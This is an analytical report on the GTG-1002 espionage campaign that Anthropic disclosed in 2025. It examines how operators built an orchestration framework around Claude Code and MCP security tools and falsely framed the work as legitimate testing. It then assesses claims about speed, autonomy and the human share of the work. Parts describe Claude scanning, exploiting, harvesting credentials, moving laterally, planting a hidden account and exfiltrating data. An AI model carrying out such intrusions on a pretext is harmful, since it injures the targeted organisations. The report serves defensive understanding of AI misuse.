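# The speed of the AI-run espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025

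## What Anthropic reported in November 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, an American AI company, announced that it had found and stopped an espionage campaign in which hackers used its AI model, Claude. The hackers targeted roughly thirty organisations and got into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, at a pace no human hacker could match. It named the group GTG-1002, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its in-house term for people it observes abusing AI. The label is now also used for the campaign itself.

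Nearly everything the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic. The main document is its thirteen-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025). A shorter web summary with the same title (Anthropic, 2025) contains one or two figures that the full report lacks. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave interviews in the days around publication. On 26 November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking for testimony. Logan Graham, the head of the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath on 17 December. The transcript is in *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026).

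### Dates, targets and intrusions

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. Graham said this was within two weeks of the first offensive activity the company could confirm. Over the next ten days, its investigators worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and passed information to the authorities. Anthropic publicly disclosed the campaign about two months after detecting it.

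The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic named none of them. It confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions among the roughly thirty targets, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) put the number at "as many as four". Anthropic told the newspaper that the attackers had not breached the US government, but would not comment on whether they had targeted any part of it. Graham told Congress that most of the attempts failed.

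The number of organisations targeted is easily confused with the number breached. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* is otherwise one of the more careful accounts, but its opening paragraph gives the number targeted, at least thirty, as the number breached.

In June 2026, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) added in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in multiple countries. The November list had no critical infrastructure category, and the paper does not explain which intrusions the term covers.

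Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. A spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry said he was not familiar with the report and objected to accusations made without evidence, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025).

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, lists "GTG-10002, as previously reported" among the groups that built their own autonomous attack frameworks. This appears to be GTG-1002, the group described in the November 2025 report. The other labels in the 2026 document all have five digits, so the extra zero probably reflects a new numbering scheme, though Anthropic does not explain it.

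### What the operators built

An agent here means an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, using a software tool to carry it out, reading the result and then choosing the next action. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for the next question after each answer, an agent can keep going for hours with a person checking on it occasionally or not at all. Claude Code is Anthropic's commercial agent for programmers, in which Claude both writes and runs code. The intruders needed its ability to run code, which also makes it useful for ordinary software work.

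GTG-1002 connected Claude Code to security software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. MCP gives a model a uniform way to call outside tools, such as a web search or a company database. The group's tools included network scanners, password crackers and programs for probing databases. Most were open-source programs that professional security testers use every day, and Anthropic found very little custom malware.

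The custom part was the attack framework, software the operators wrote around Claude. It split an intrusion into small technical tasks and gave each one to a sub-agent, an instance of Claude responsible for that task alone. It also recorded what the sub-agents found and moved the operation from one phase to the next. The operators falsely presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing.

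The framework stopped for a person's approval before moving from surveying a target to breaking in, before using stolen credentials to go deeper into a network, and before the final choice of what data to take. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that the person would say "Yes, continue" or "Don't continue", and sometimes ask Claude whether it was sure. Anthropic uses the term "tactical" only for the hands-on steps of an intrusion between these approval gates, not for choosing targets or authorising stages.

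Anthropic believed this to be the first documented case of a large-scale cyberattack executed without substantial human intervention. It compared the campaign with a June 2025 case it had called "vibe hacking", in which an intruder also used Claude against live networks but people directed the operation throughout. A later study by Guru and colleagues gives some idea of what Anthropic thinks the difference is. They examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, counted the attack techniques each one used, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. GTG-1002 scored 100. It used 30 techniques, against a median of 16, but several accounts rated low-risk used more than 30, so the number of techniques could not explain the score. The researchers attributed the score to the way the framework chained the techniques together, with Claude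 executing the steps and deciding what to do next. Anthropic devised the score, which partly measures how much the model contributed, so a heavily automated campaign was always likely to rank high. The technique count is more informative, and it fits the full report's account of ordinary tools managed in an unusual way.

### The six phases

Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases.

1. Human operators chose an organisation, entered it into the framework as a target and started the run.
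2. Claude carried out reconnaissance, cataloguing the target's systems and services and looking for possible weaknesses.
3. Claude tested those weaknesses, wrote code to exploit the promising ones and set out its findings for an operator, who decided whether the break-in should go ahead.
4. Once inside, Claude collected credentials (usernames, passwords, certificates), worked out which systems each one opened, and used them for lateral movement.
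5. Claude searched databases, extracted information and sorted it by its value as intelligence, after which an operator approved what would finally leave the network.
6. Claude documented the work in structured files, so that a different operator, or a later session, could pick up where the last one had stopped.

Lateral movement, in the fourth phase, means moving from one compromised system to others in the same network. MITRE's *Lateral Movement*, an entry in a reference catalogue that many security teams use, describes it as the techniques for entering and controlling remote systems on a network. Intruders need it because the first machine they reach often doesn't hold what they came for, and they may have to pass through several systems and accounts to get to it.

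The numbered phases overlapped. Documentation went on during all of them, and the framework worked on several targets at once, keeping a separate record for each, so Claude could be surveying one organisation while it sorted stolen files from another. Most of the attempts failed, so only a few of the thirty or so targets can have gone through every phase. Where an intrusion succeeded, Anthropic saw signs that the group handed its access to other teams for longer-term use, which would put the later stages of the spying beyond what the company could observe.

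Graham gave Congress a shorter version with the same content, in three steps: reconnaissance, the search for vulnerabilities, and exploitation combined with theft.

### The claims about speed

News coverage focused mostly on three figures. The first was the share of the tactical work that Claude executed independently, which was 80 to 90 percent. The second was the number of times a person had to decide something, which Anthropic put at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". That estimate appears only in the web summary, and "campaign" there seems to mean the attack on a single target, since the full report also describes separate campaigns running at the same time. The third was the request rate. At the peak of the activity, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic corrected its wording of this rate the day after publication.

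In computing, a request is usually a message in which one program asks another to do or return something. Anthropic did not specify which messages it counted. They could be calls to the Claude model or commands that Claude sent to its tools. A single call to the model can set off many actions by a scanner. The full report also switches between "requests" and "operations" in the same sentence.

Anthropic's Klein also gave a looser estimate, telling CyberScoop that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. Graham repeated the figure in his testimony as a preliminary estimate and said that one human operator had managed the work.

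These claims do not all describe speed. The 80 to 90 percent figure is the share of the work the AI did, and a slow agent could do 90 percent of a slow intrusion. The number of human decisions shows how often the work might have to wait for somebody, but not how long it waited. Even the ten-person estimate mixes speed with volume, because one operator watching ten targets could do the work of ten people without any single target being compromised sooner.

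Operational tempo, the general term for how fast an intrusion proceeds, covers at least three separate quantities.

- Request rate is the number of actions per second or per minute. It measures how busy the machinery is.
- Time per phase is how long one stage takes, for instance from the start of a scan to a finished list of weaknesses.
- Time from start to useful result runs from the moment an operator enters a target to the moment the operator holds something of value, such as working access or genuine secret data.

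An attack can have a high request rate and short phases but still take a long time to produce a useful result. Suppose an agent tries several thousand combinations of accounts and systems in ten minutes and lists the logins it marks as working. If the operator doesn't check the list until the next morning, and then finds that half the logins fail, the time to a useful result is most of a day, possibly longer. Conversely, an intruder with one good password may reach a database within the hour through a few dozen unhurried actions.

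The third quantity usually matters most to someone defending a network, since it determines how long they have to notice the intruder and shut them out. The second is useful because it shows where the time goes. Request rate matters mainly for detection, because a burst of automated activity looks different from a person typing.

Anthropic gave a request rate only for the campaign's peak. It also gave times for two worked examples, as ranges of hours for Claude and minutes for the operator. Neither the full report nor the web summary gives the time that any successful intrusion took, from the entry of the target to data that the operators had checked and could use.

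## How parallel agents reached several requests a second

The operators reached several requests a second by running many copies of Claude in parallel, while their attack framework kept the copies supplied with tasks. No single copy had to work quickly, because even if each agent takes ten seconds per step, hardly faster than a practised person at a keyboard, thirty agents complete three steps a second as long as there are tasks to hand out.

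### How the framework divided the work

After an operator entered a target, Claude planned the job and divided it among sub-agents. Several could work at once when their tasks were independent, such as surveying different parts of a network.

Conventional program code, which Anthropic called the "orchestration logic", kept track of the work. The framework also adapted each new request to the results of earlier ones. For example, if a scan found a database, the next task could be to examine it. A person directing the same work through a chatbot would have to read every result and write every follow-up instruction, so the work could go no faster than that person could read and type.

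Anthropic's description does not make clear how much of the sequencing came from Claude and how much from the code. One paragraph of the full report describes Claude as the system that breaks attacks down into tasks, and the next describes it as an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system. In its letter to Amodei, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) took Claude to be both. The difference matters for judging how autonomous Claude was, because code that hands out tasks in a fixed order leaves the model little to decide.

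The sub-agents reached their tools through MCP servers, programs that each give a model access to a particular kind of tool. Anthropic listed servers for running commands on dedicated testing machines, operating a web browser, analysing code, testing systematically for weaknesses and confirming through a separate channel that a test had worked. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues added that Claude Code ran on a standard Linux system for security testing, with open-source testing tools attached as MCP servers. That system comes with many tools already installed, so the operators mainly had to build the connections. These saved time at every step because Claude could start a tool, read its output and start the next one without anybody copying text between windows.

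The group also spread the work across user accounts. In written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham described a network of many accounts that used separate instances of Claude for parts of the attacks on different targets. He presented this as concealment, since each part often looked harmless on its own. It would also have let the group do more work at once. Anthropic's developer documentation lists an error for customers whose organisation reaches its rate limit, so a group that relied on one account might have had to wait.

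The framework's stored records also saved time. A language model normally begins each session with no memory of the previous one and can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the records made up for both limits. Anthropic found that Claude resumed where it had left off across sessions spanning several days, so the operators did not have to reconstruct an attack's progress by hand.

The records helped because Claude had gathered so much material. In one successful intrusion, it had mapped a complete network across several ranges of addresses, and against other targets it had catalogued hundreds of services and connection points. Without the records, a new session might have had to repeat part of that work. They reduced the number of requests the group needed but didn't raise the request rate, and the reduction probably mattered more for how quickly the group got a useful result.

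### The corrected request rate

Anthropic's web summary, published on 13 November 2025, gave the peak rate as "thousands of requests per second". The next day Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and added a correction notice at the foot of the page. The full report says the peak included thousands of requests, at "sustained request rates of multiple operations per second".

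The request rates in the two versions of the summary differ by a factor of hundreds. If the peak consisted of 5,000 requests at 2.5 a second, it would have lasted about 33 minutes. At 1,000 a second, the same requests would have taken five seconds, and an hour at that rate would have produced 3.6 million requests.

Anthropic published neither an exact total nor an exact rate, so the figures of 5,000 requests and 2.5 a second are only illustrations. Its wording fits anything from 2,000 requests at five a second, which would take less than seven minutes, to 9,000 at two a second, which would take 75 minutes. The word "often" also allows for slower stretches, which would lengthen the period somewhat. Even so, the peak may have lasted only an hour or two in a campaign that went on for days, so multiplying the peak rate by the length of the whole campaign would give far too many requests.

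The two figures also imply very different costs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated the price of a single call to Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, in a long session. With 100,000 tokens of earlier context (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), 1,000 tokens of new input and 1,000 of output, the call cost about eight cents. At that price, 5,000 calls would cost around $400, while an hour at 1,000 calls a second would cost about $290,000. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because GTG-1002 used an earlier model and may have paid in some other way. They also assume that each request was a call to the model. Still, a small team could run up a $400 bill in an afternoon, and Anthropic would have found it hard to overlook $290,000 of use in an hour.

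### How the wrong figure survived

Some news outlets used the corrected wording, including Fortune (2025) in its article of 14 November. Others kept the old figure, or began using it after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

In October 2026, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Powered 90% of Chinese Espionage Campaign* still contained the claim that Claude "could make thousands of requests per second". A news item from LexisNexis, a legal information company, has the same number. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*, written the week after the disclosure, also changed "requests" to "actions", making it "thousands of actions per second". This is a larger claim, because a request could be a small exchange between two programs, whereas an action by a hacking agent suggests a step in the attack.

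The error did the most damage in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article about the December hearing. Lee wrote it for the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation where he is chief AI officer. He used the figure twice, the first time as a quotation from Anthropic. Graham gave no request rate in his opening statement or written testimony, where he spoke of speed and scale only in general terms. Lee's quotation matches the original web summary, which Anthropic had corrected more than a month before the hearing.

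Lee then based an argument on the wrong figure. Anthropic had taken up to two weeks to detect the campaign, and he wrote that throughout that time an AI working at thousands of requests a second had been free to go after some 30 organisations. He concluded that the problem was the ratio of attack speed to detection speed. But even 1,000 requests a second would come to about 1.2 billion over two weeks, and Anthropic had described only thousands of requests at the peak. The gap between attack speed and detection speed was therefore much smaller than Lee's figure implied. His underlying worry doesn't depend on that figure, because two weeks is a long time for an intruder working at almost any pace.

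The correction was easy to miss because it sits at the bottom of a long page. The new sentence also still contains "thousands", "requests" and "per second", so a reader who remembers the old figure could skim past the change. The House committee's letter of 26 November gave no rate and described only a speed and scale "unattainable for human operators".

### How many requests ran at once

A rate can be turned into an estimate of how many requests were in progress at the same moment. The tool for this is Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues that John Little proved in 1961:

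$$L = \lambda W$$

Here $\lambda$ is the average number of requests that start each second, $W$ is the average time each takes, and $L$ is the average number in progress at any moment.

Over a period of $T$ seconds, $\lambda T$ requests start. Each is in progress for $W$ seconds, so together they take $\lambda T W$ seconds of work. Dividing that by $T$ gives an average of $\lambda W$ requests in progress. The result is slightly off because some requests straddle the beginning or end of the period, but this hardly matters when a burst lasts half an hour and each request takes seconds.

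At three requests a second, with each request taking ten seconds, about 30 requests are in progress at once. If each agent waits for one request to finish before making the next, about 30 agents are working at once. The ten seconds is an assumption, and the estimate depends heavily on it.

| Requests per second | In progress at 2 seconds each | In progress at 10 seconds each | In progress at 60 seconds each |
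|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 120 |
| 3 | 6 | 30 | 180 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 300 |

Epoch AI timed how long 2026 models took to begin answering prompts of different lengths, which gives some idea of how realistic ten seconds is. Its fitted lines put the wait for a prompt of 100,000 tokens at about 1.8 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5 and 3.8 seconds for Claude Opus 5. At 900,000 tokens, the waits are roughly 12 and 21 seconds.

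These are times to the first token only, with the models' reasoning switched off. An agent also has to write the rest of its answer and wait for a tool to run before its next step. But Epoch AI made the models process most of each prompt afresh, whereas an agent usually resends text that the provider has already processed and stored, which tends to shorten the wait. Ten seconds is a reasonable guess for a short step by one agent. I would not be surprised if the true average were a few times higher or lower.

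The published rate is therefore compatible with anything from half a dozen busy agents to a few hundred. The middle of the table matches the campaign's thirty or so targets only by coincidence.

Running agents in parallel let the group make requests faster. If each request took an agent ten seconds, one agent would need almost 14 hours to make 5,000 requests, while thirty agents would need about 28 minutes.

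That gain applies only to work that can be divided. Agents can split up a survey of several hundred services, with one examining a web server while another looks at a database. A break-in is harder to divide, because an agent can't use a password before finding it or explore an internal network before getting in. Parallel agents let the group cover more organisations and systems in the same time, but did much less to shorten the time it took to work all the way into any one network.

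Anthropic did not state whether the peak rate it reported covered one target, one account or the whole campaign. If it covered the whole campaign, the pace against each target was modest. Three requests a second across ten active targets would average about one request per target every three seconds.

### What counted as a request

The requests could have been calls to the model, tool calls or traffic to targets, and each leaves traces in a different place. Calls to the model arrive at Anthropic's servers. Tool calls are Claude's instructions to scanners, browsers and other programs, which in this campaign ran on machines the operators controlled. Traffic to targets is what those programs then send to the victims' systems.

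Anthropic wrote that it could see only how people used Claude. It would have had a direct record of calls to the model, and it could have counted tool calls too, because Claude's instructions to a tool are part of the model's output. It would not have seen traffic to the targets, except where a tool returned results to Claude. The published rate is therefore almost certainly a count of model calls or tool calls. The full report uses the word "operations" in the same sentence as the rate, which fits tool calls a little better.

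Whether we count model calls or tool calls makes only a modest difference to the rate. An agent normally calls the model, runs a tool, and calls the model again with the result, so the two counts rise together. They can still differ, because one answer from the model can contain several tool calls. The choice matters more when applying Little's law, since a scan may run for minutes while a model call usually takes seconds.

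Traffic to the targets could have been much heavier than the request rate suggests, because a single tool call can start a scan that sends thousands of messages. A victim's security team would see this traffic, but Anthropic published no rate for it. Lee argued that the targets' defenders could not observe the opening stages of the intrusion because those stages took place inside Anthropic's systems. That is true of Claude's planning and the code it wrote, but Anthropic described the scanning and testing as directed at the targets' own infrastructure. Those steps would have reached the targets' networks, whether or not anyone was monitoring them.

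### Whether the rate proves autonomy

Anthropic wrote that the campaign's tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". It also cited tempo and request volume among its reasons for estimating that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

A person could not have written each request by hand. At the peak, requests came about as fast as someone typing 40 words a minute presses single keys, which is roughly three a second. A team of ten could not have kept up either, because each member would have had to make a request about every three seconds. Graham's comparison with a ten-person team must therefore refer to the amount of work done, which experienced people would presumably have completed with far fewer requests.

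But interactive use of an agent can produce the same rate. When a programmer gives Claude Code one instruction, it may make dozens of requests before it needs another. An office with thirty such sessions running, each making a request every ten seconds, would reach three requests a second, even though a programmer is directing every session. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, about 80 percent used Claude Code, so requests at machine pace were probably not unusual among them.

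A simple script could also reach this rate. For example, a company might use a program that sends each customer email to a language model and files it according to the answer. The program could make several calls a second, but the model would never choose what to do next. GTG-1002's framework contained code that managed the order of the work, so some of its speed may have come from this kind of automation. By contrast, an agent working alone might take only one step every twenty seconds and still make every decision itself.

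Conventional scanners are far faster than anything Anthropic reported. In 2013, Zakir Durumeric, Eric Wustrow and J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan presented ZMap, an open-source scanner for internet research. They reported that one machine with a fast connection could use it to probe the whole public IPv4 address space, nearly four billion addresses, in under 45 minutes. That is more than a million probes a second, a rate at which 5,000 probes take a few thousandths of a second.

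A probe of this sort is a tiny, uniform message, whereas a call to a language model may involve processing as much text as a book contains, so the two rates measure different kinds of work. The comparison still shows that a machine can far exceed human speed without AI. Several requests a second would be very slow for a scanner, but it is about what one would expect from a few dozen agents.

Better evidence of autonomy would show that Claude chose each step based on what it had just found, and how many steps it took between human messages. Anthropic's report describes Claude adapting to its findings in this way. For example, Claude worked out which stolen credentials opened which systems, and identified valuable systems in a network it had mapped itself. A fixed script would struggle to do this in a network its author had never seen. These descriptions support the claim of autonomy much better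 than the request rate does, but Anthropic published only summaries, without the underlying logs.

In their 2026 study, Guru and colleagues repeated the claim but gave neither a request rate nor a count of steps between human instructions. They classified what they observed using MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, which they noted has no entries for autonomous orchestration or for decisions an AI makes during an attack. They described GTG-1002's agent as making such decisions in real time, and treated some of its techniques as indirect signs of this.

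Graham said in his written testimony that the operators kept to the Chinese working day, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays. Anthropic used this as evidence of who they were. It also suggests that human schedules shaped at least some of the activity, since the framework had to wait for a person's approval at certain points. Claude may have continued other tasks during the breaks. An hour-by-hour record of requests would show whether it did, and would be better evidence of its autonomy than the peak rate.

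### More data in than text out

Anthropic's second argument was that a "substantial disparity between data inputs and text outputs" confirmed that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for people to read.

If Anthropic saw far more input than output, Claude was probably doing something other than giving advice. A person who asks a chatbot for hacking advice types a short question and gets a long answer, whereas a model that picks out a few important records from a stolen database reads much more text than it writes.

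However, agents show that pattern whatever they are working on, because the software normally resends the whole session history to the model at each step, including every earlier tool result. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and each one adds 1,000 tokens to the history, 200 written by the model and 800 returned by a tool. By the end, the model has written 20,000 tokens and received about five million, so input exceeds output by about 250 to 1. If each piece of text is counted only once, the tools supplied 80,000 tokens and the ratio is 4 to 1.

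Epoch AI's pricing example has a similar imbalance, with about 100 input tokens for every output token. Epoch AI chose the numbers to illustrate costs rather than measuring them in real sessions, but the example involves no stolen data. A programmer fixing a bug in a large codebase could produce the same ratio.

A high ratio of input to output also doesn't distinguish autonomous work from interactive work. Somebody could upload a stolen customer list, ask Claude for a one-page summary, and read it before deciding what to ask next. Far more text would go in than come out, even though a person directed every step. In both of Anthropic's worked examples from this campaign, Claude also wrote a report for the human operator, but a short report at the end of a long search hardly changes the ratio.

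Anthropic did not publish the ratio or say whether it had counted repeated text. It may well have had stronger grounds for its conclusion than the ratio, because its investigators could examine the inputs. If those contained password tables or internal documents from the targets, they would be direct evidence that Claude was processing stolen material. Investigators would still need to know the order of the instructions to tell whether Claude or a person had decided what to do with that material, and they could not learn that order from the volume of text.

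## How the work was divided between the AI and its operators

Anthropic's two timed examples are the most detailed evidence of who did what, although each covers only part of an intrusion.

### The two timed examples

The first example runs from the initial scan of a target to a foothold inside its network. Anthropic put Claude's part at one to four hours and the operator's at two to ten minutes. Claude surveyed the target's systems, found a weakness, wrote code to exploit it, confirmed that the code worked and reported its findings. The operator read the findings and approved the break-in. Claude then broke in and began to explore the services inside. The law firm Paul Weiss also read the example as placing the approval just before the break-in.

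The operator gave this approval only after Claude had tested the target and confirmed from its responses that the weakness was real. The operator then decided only whether to exploit it. A defender watching the network might have seen hostile traffic well before any person approved the break-in.

In the second example, Claude used previously stolen credentials to log in to a database. It mapped the database's structure, extracted account details and password hashes, and identified the accounts with the widest access. It also created a hidden account to get back in later. Then it downloaded the results, sorted them by their intelligence value and wrote a summary. All this took two to six hours. The operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the summary and approving the final choice of data to take.

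It is a little odd that Claude downloaded the data to a "local system" before the operator approved taking it. Anthropic did not say where that system was. If it belonged to the operators, the data had already left the victim's network, and the approval settled only what they would keep. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes this approval as a decision about the "scope and retention" of stolen data, which allows for that reading.

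Neither example includes the approval step between them, in which operators reviewed the credentials Claude had collected and authorised their use for lateral movement. Anthropic gave no times for that step. The times in the two examples can be added, but the total is not the length of a whole intrusion.

| Stage | Claude's time | People's time | People's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scan to foothold | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 1–14% |
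| Database extraction | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1–14% |
| Both | 3–10 hours | 7–30 minutes | 1–14% |

The ends of that range are unlikely. The figure is 1 percent only if Claude takes the longest time and the operator the shortest, and 14 percent only if the reverse is true. Pairing the two short times gives about 4 percent, and pairing the two long times gives about 5 percent.

Anthropic did not say whether Claude's hours were elapsed time or the combined time of several sub-agents. Three sub-agents working in parallel for an hour would count as one hour by the first measure and three by the second. The operator's minutes are presumably time spent on the review itself and may not include the time a finished result waited to be reviewed.

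Matteo Wong's article for The Atlantic, *Chatbots Are Becoming Really, Really Good Criminals* (2025), says Claude worked alone for hours, followed by reviews as short as a couple of minutes. That review time matches the lower end of Anthropic's range, but Wong had interviewed Klein, so the article isn't independent confirmation. VentureBeat made a much stronger claim, that campaigns of three to six months had shrunk to between 24 and 48 hours. It named no source for these figures, and neither is in Anthropic's report. Klein told VentureBeat only that work that once took months now takes days.

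### Counting the human decisions

The three approval gates account for only some of the four to six decisions in Anthropic's web summary, which doesn't list them.

Other statements suggest what the extra human decisions were. A person had to choose the target. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude sent a person its list of a target's systems and began testing them for weaknesses only after that person had reviewed the list. The full report also mentions separate authorisation for access to "particularly sensitive systems". Together with the three gates, these make six.

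This account is a reconstruction, and the evidence for it is not fully consistent. In the first timed example, Claude goes from scanning to a working exploit without stopping for the operators, but Klein described a stop in between. The operators may have reviewed the scan in some intrusions but not others, which would also explain why Anthropic gave a range.

A decision could also take more than one message. In remarks that Technology Magazine (2026) reprinted, Klein said people were involved only at "a few critical chokepoints", and one of his examples was an operator telling Claude that something didn't look right. Claude would then have had to check its work and report back before the operator could decide. Four to six decisions could therefore mean a dozen or more human messages, but Anthropic has not published a message count.

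### What the 80 to 90 percent measures

Anthropic put the human share at "10 to 20 percent of total effort". The timed examples reach that range only at their upper end, and the more natural pairings give 4 or 5 percent. But Anthropic never defined effort, and if it means something other than time, the figures need not match.

In written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham said that Claude had automated 80 to 90 percent of the campaign's tasks, and that in the remaining 10 to 20 percent the operators reviewed Claude's output and directed the models. His wording suggests that the percentages are a count of tasks, in which two minutes of reading would count as much as two hours of scanning.

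In Anthropic's two examples, the human share of the work depends on whether it is measured by time or by steps. Claude has five steps in the first example and nine in the second. The operator has two in each, reviewing the findings and then approving the next move, so people perform four of the eighteen steps, or 22 percent. If reviewing and approving count as one step, the human share is two of sixteen, or 12.5 percent. Both shares are close to the published figure, whereas people account for 1 to 14 percent of the time in the same examples. Anthropic probably counted something like steps across the whole campaign, though it has not confirmed this.

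The sources also differ on what the percentage is a share of. The full report applies it only to tactical work, while the web summary applies it to "the campaign", which should also include choosing targets and authorising stages. In his spoken testimony, Graham applied it to the work "that previously required humans to do", which compares the campaign with an imagined one run by people. A figure that is accurate for one of these could be quite wrong for another.

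### From a percentage to a ten-person team

If people do a tenth of the work, each hour they put in supports ten hours' worth of work in total. A human share of 10 to 20 percent therefore implies five to ten times as much work per person. Klein's estimate that the job would have needed about ten people is at the top of that range.

The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the estimate of a ten-person team may only restate the percentage as a number of people. When Graham repeated the estimate to Congress, he gave the 80 to 90 percent figure as an example in the next sentence.

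The multiplier depends heavily on what is counted. If work is measured in time instead of tasks, a human share of 1 to 14 percent would imply anything from seven to nearly ninety times as much work per person. That calculation treats an hour of Claude's work as equal to an hour of a person's, which nobody has shown. Claude also did some work that a human team would not have done. An experienced intruder might have ignored most of the hundreds of services Claude catalogued, and no human team would have produced the particular false results that Claude's operators had to check.

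The number of operators is also unknown. "One human operator" in Graham's comparison describes a ratio. The framework kept records that let one operator take over from another, which suggests that the group had several. VentureBeat attributed to Anthropic's report the claim that traditional campaigns required "10-15 skilled operators", but the claim does not appear in the report.

### The work that the percentage leaves out

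The operators had to build the attack framework before Claude could do any of this. Klein called that the hardest part of the system and said it was "human intensive". Somebody also had to set up servers and connect the tools. Graham said the preparation also included a network of many accounts and a private network to hide where the activity came from. The timed examples don't include any of this work, and a percentage of tactical work would also leave it out.

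Anthropic did not say how long the framework took to build, so the human work it added can only be illustrated with assumed figures. If two developers spent a month on it, about 320 hours in all, that would be nearly eleven hours of human work for each of thirty targets, compared with at most half an hour at the two timed gates. Even if Claude worked ten hours on every target, people would have supplied just over half of the total time.

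The framework only has to be built once, so the human share of the work falls with every new target the group uses it against. Over 300 targets, the same 320 hours come to a little over an hour each. The thirty targets in this campaign may have been only the first. Whether 80 to 90 percent is a fair description of the AI's share depends partly on whether it refers to this campaign or to the next one run with the same software.

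Other intruders may not have to do all of that work themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that publicly available frameworks reproduce much of the same software. By then, it had seen this way of operating spread to every class of attacker it investigated, with people still setting the targets and reviewing the stolen data.

### Why approval gates limit the speed

A process that is part automated and part manual can go only as fast as its manual part allows. Computer scientists express this with Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument in 1967 about computers with many processors:

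$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + \dfrac{p}{s}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the original time that can be sped up, $s$ is how many times faster that share becomes, and $S$ is the overall speed-up. If the original job takes one unit of time, the part that cannot be sped up still takes $1 - p$, and the rest shrinks from $p$ to $p/s$. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the formula.

If Claude took over work that had filled 90 percent of a human team's time, and did it ten times faster, the whole job would go about 5.3 times faster. If the share were 80 percent, the job would go about 3.6 times faster. However fast Claude became, the speed-up could never exceed ten times in the first case or five in the second, because the remaining human work would take as long as before. These numbers assume that Anthropic's percentages are shares of a human team's time, which is only one possible reading.

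The law also applies to making Claude faster. Suppose a run has six hours of work by Claude and 20 minutes of review, which is within the range of the two examples combined. If Claude worked twice as fast, the total would fall from 6 hours 20 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes, a drop of nearly half. So when an operator is always at the desk, the gates add very little time, and the length of the run depends mostly on Claude's speed.

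If the run has five gates and each result waits an hour before the operator gets to it, the total becomes 11 hours 20 minutes. Doubling Claude's speed cuts that only to 8 hours 20 minutes. Even if Claude finished instantly, the run would still take more than five hours, almost all of it waiting time, which Anthropic's figures for human minutes probably don't include.

Waiting for approval slows each intrusion more than it slows the campaign, because Claude can work on other targets in the meantime. Reviewing need not have been a bottleneck either. At 30 minutes per target for the two timed gates, one operator could handle 18 targets in a nine-hour day, and most of the roughly thirty targets never reached the second gate.

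### Office hours

How long a result waited depended on when the operators were at work. Graham described a working-day pattern, and Klein told CyberScoop that usage logs showed the group mostly active from 9am to 6pm, with no work at weekends. That is 45 of the 168 hours in a week, or 27 percent. The pattern in Wong's article is stricter, with no activity at all outside the workday and a lunch break "like clockwork".

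Suppose that Claude finishes a task at 18:10 on a Friday and needs approval to continue. If the operator returns at 9:00 on Monday, the result waits almost 63 hours for a review that may take five minutes. On a Tuesday evening, the same result would wait just under 15 hours. If Claude ran around the clock and finished tasks at random times of the week, the average wait would be about 14 and a half hours, longer than all of Claude's work in the two examples.

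The operators could avoid most of that by starting runs in the morning. A one-to-four-hour run that starts at nine finishes by one o'clock. At the shortest published times, both examples would fit into one working day. At the longest, they would take ten and a half hours including the reviews, so the last approval would wait until the next morning.

The simplest reading of Klein's account is that Claude, like its operators, was mostly idle in the evenings and at weekends, though Claude's hours are harder to establish. If it had worked through the night, Anthropic's usage logs should contain calls to the model throughout those hours.

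The lunch break is hard to reconcile with Claude being left alone for hours. A run of several hours that started at ten would continue through lunch with nobody present, so a regular midday gap in the calls would mean that Claude was stopping too. Either the runs were shorter and needed more attention than the examples suggest, or Klein was describing only the messages that people sent, which would not directly show what Claude did at lunch or overnight.

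The gates would have kept Claude from working much at night or on weekends. Its longest run in the examples is six hours. If an operator started a six-hour run at 6pm every weekday, Claude would reach a gate by midnight and stop. It would then work at most 75 hours a week, or 45 percent of the time. It could have worked longer only if the framework had a queue of new targets, but Anthropic described operators entering targets by hand. Claude most likely ran mainly during office hours and sometimes into the evening.

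Michael Coates, a former Twitter security chief who testified alongside Graham, predicted that AI agents would let attackers operate at any hour without stopping for sleep. GTG-1002 seems to have made little use of that ability. AI saved its operators time while they were working, but they lost much of that time when they stopped for the day.

### The dispute over autonomy

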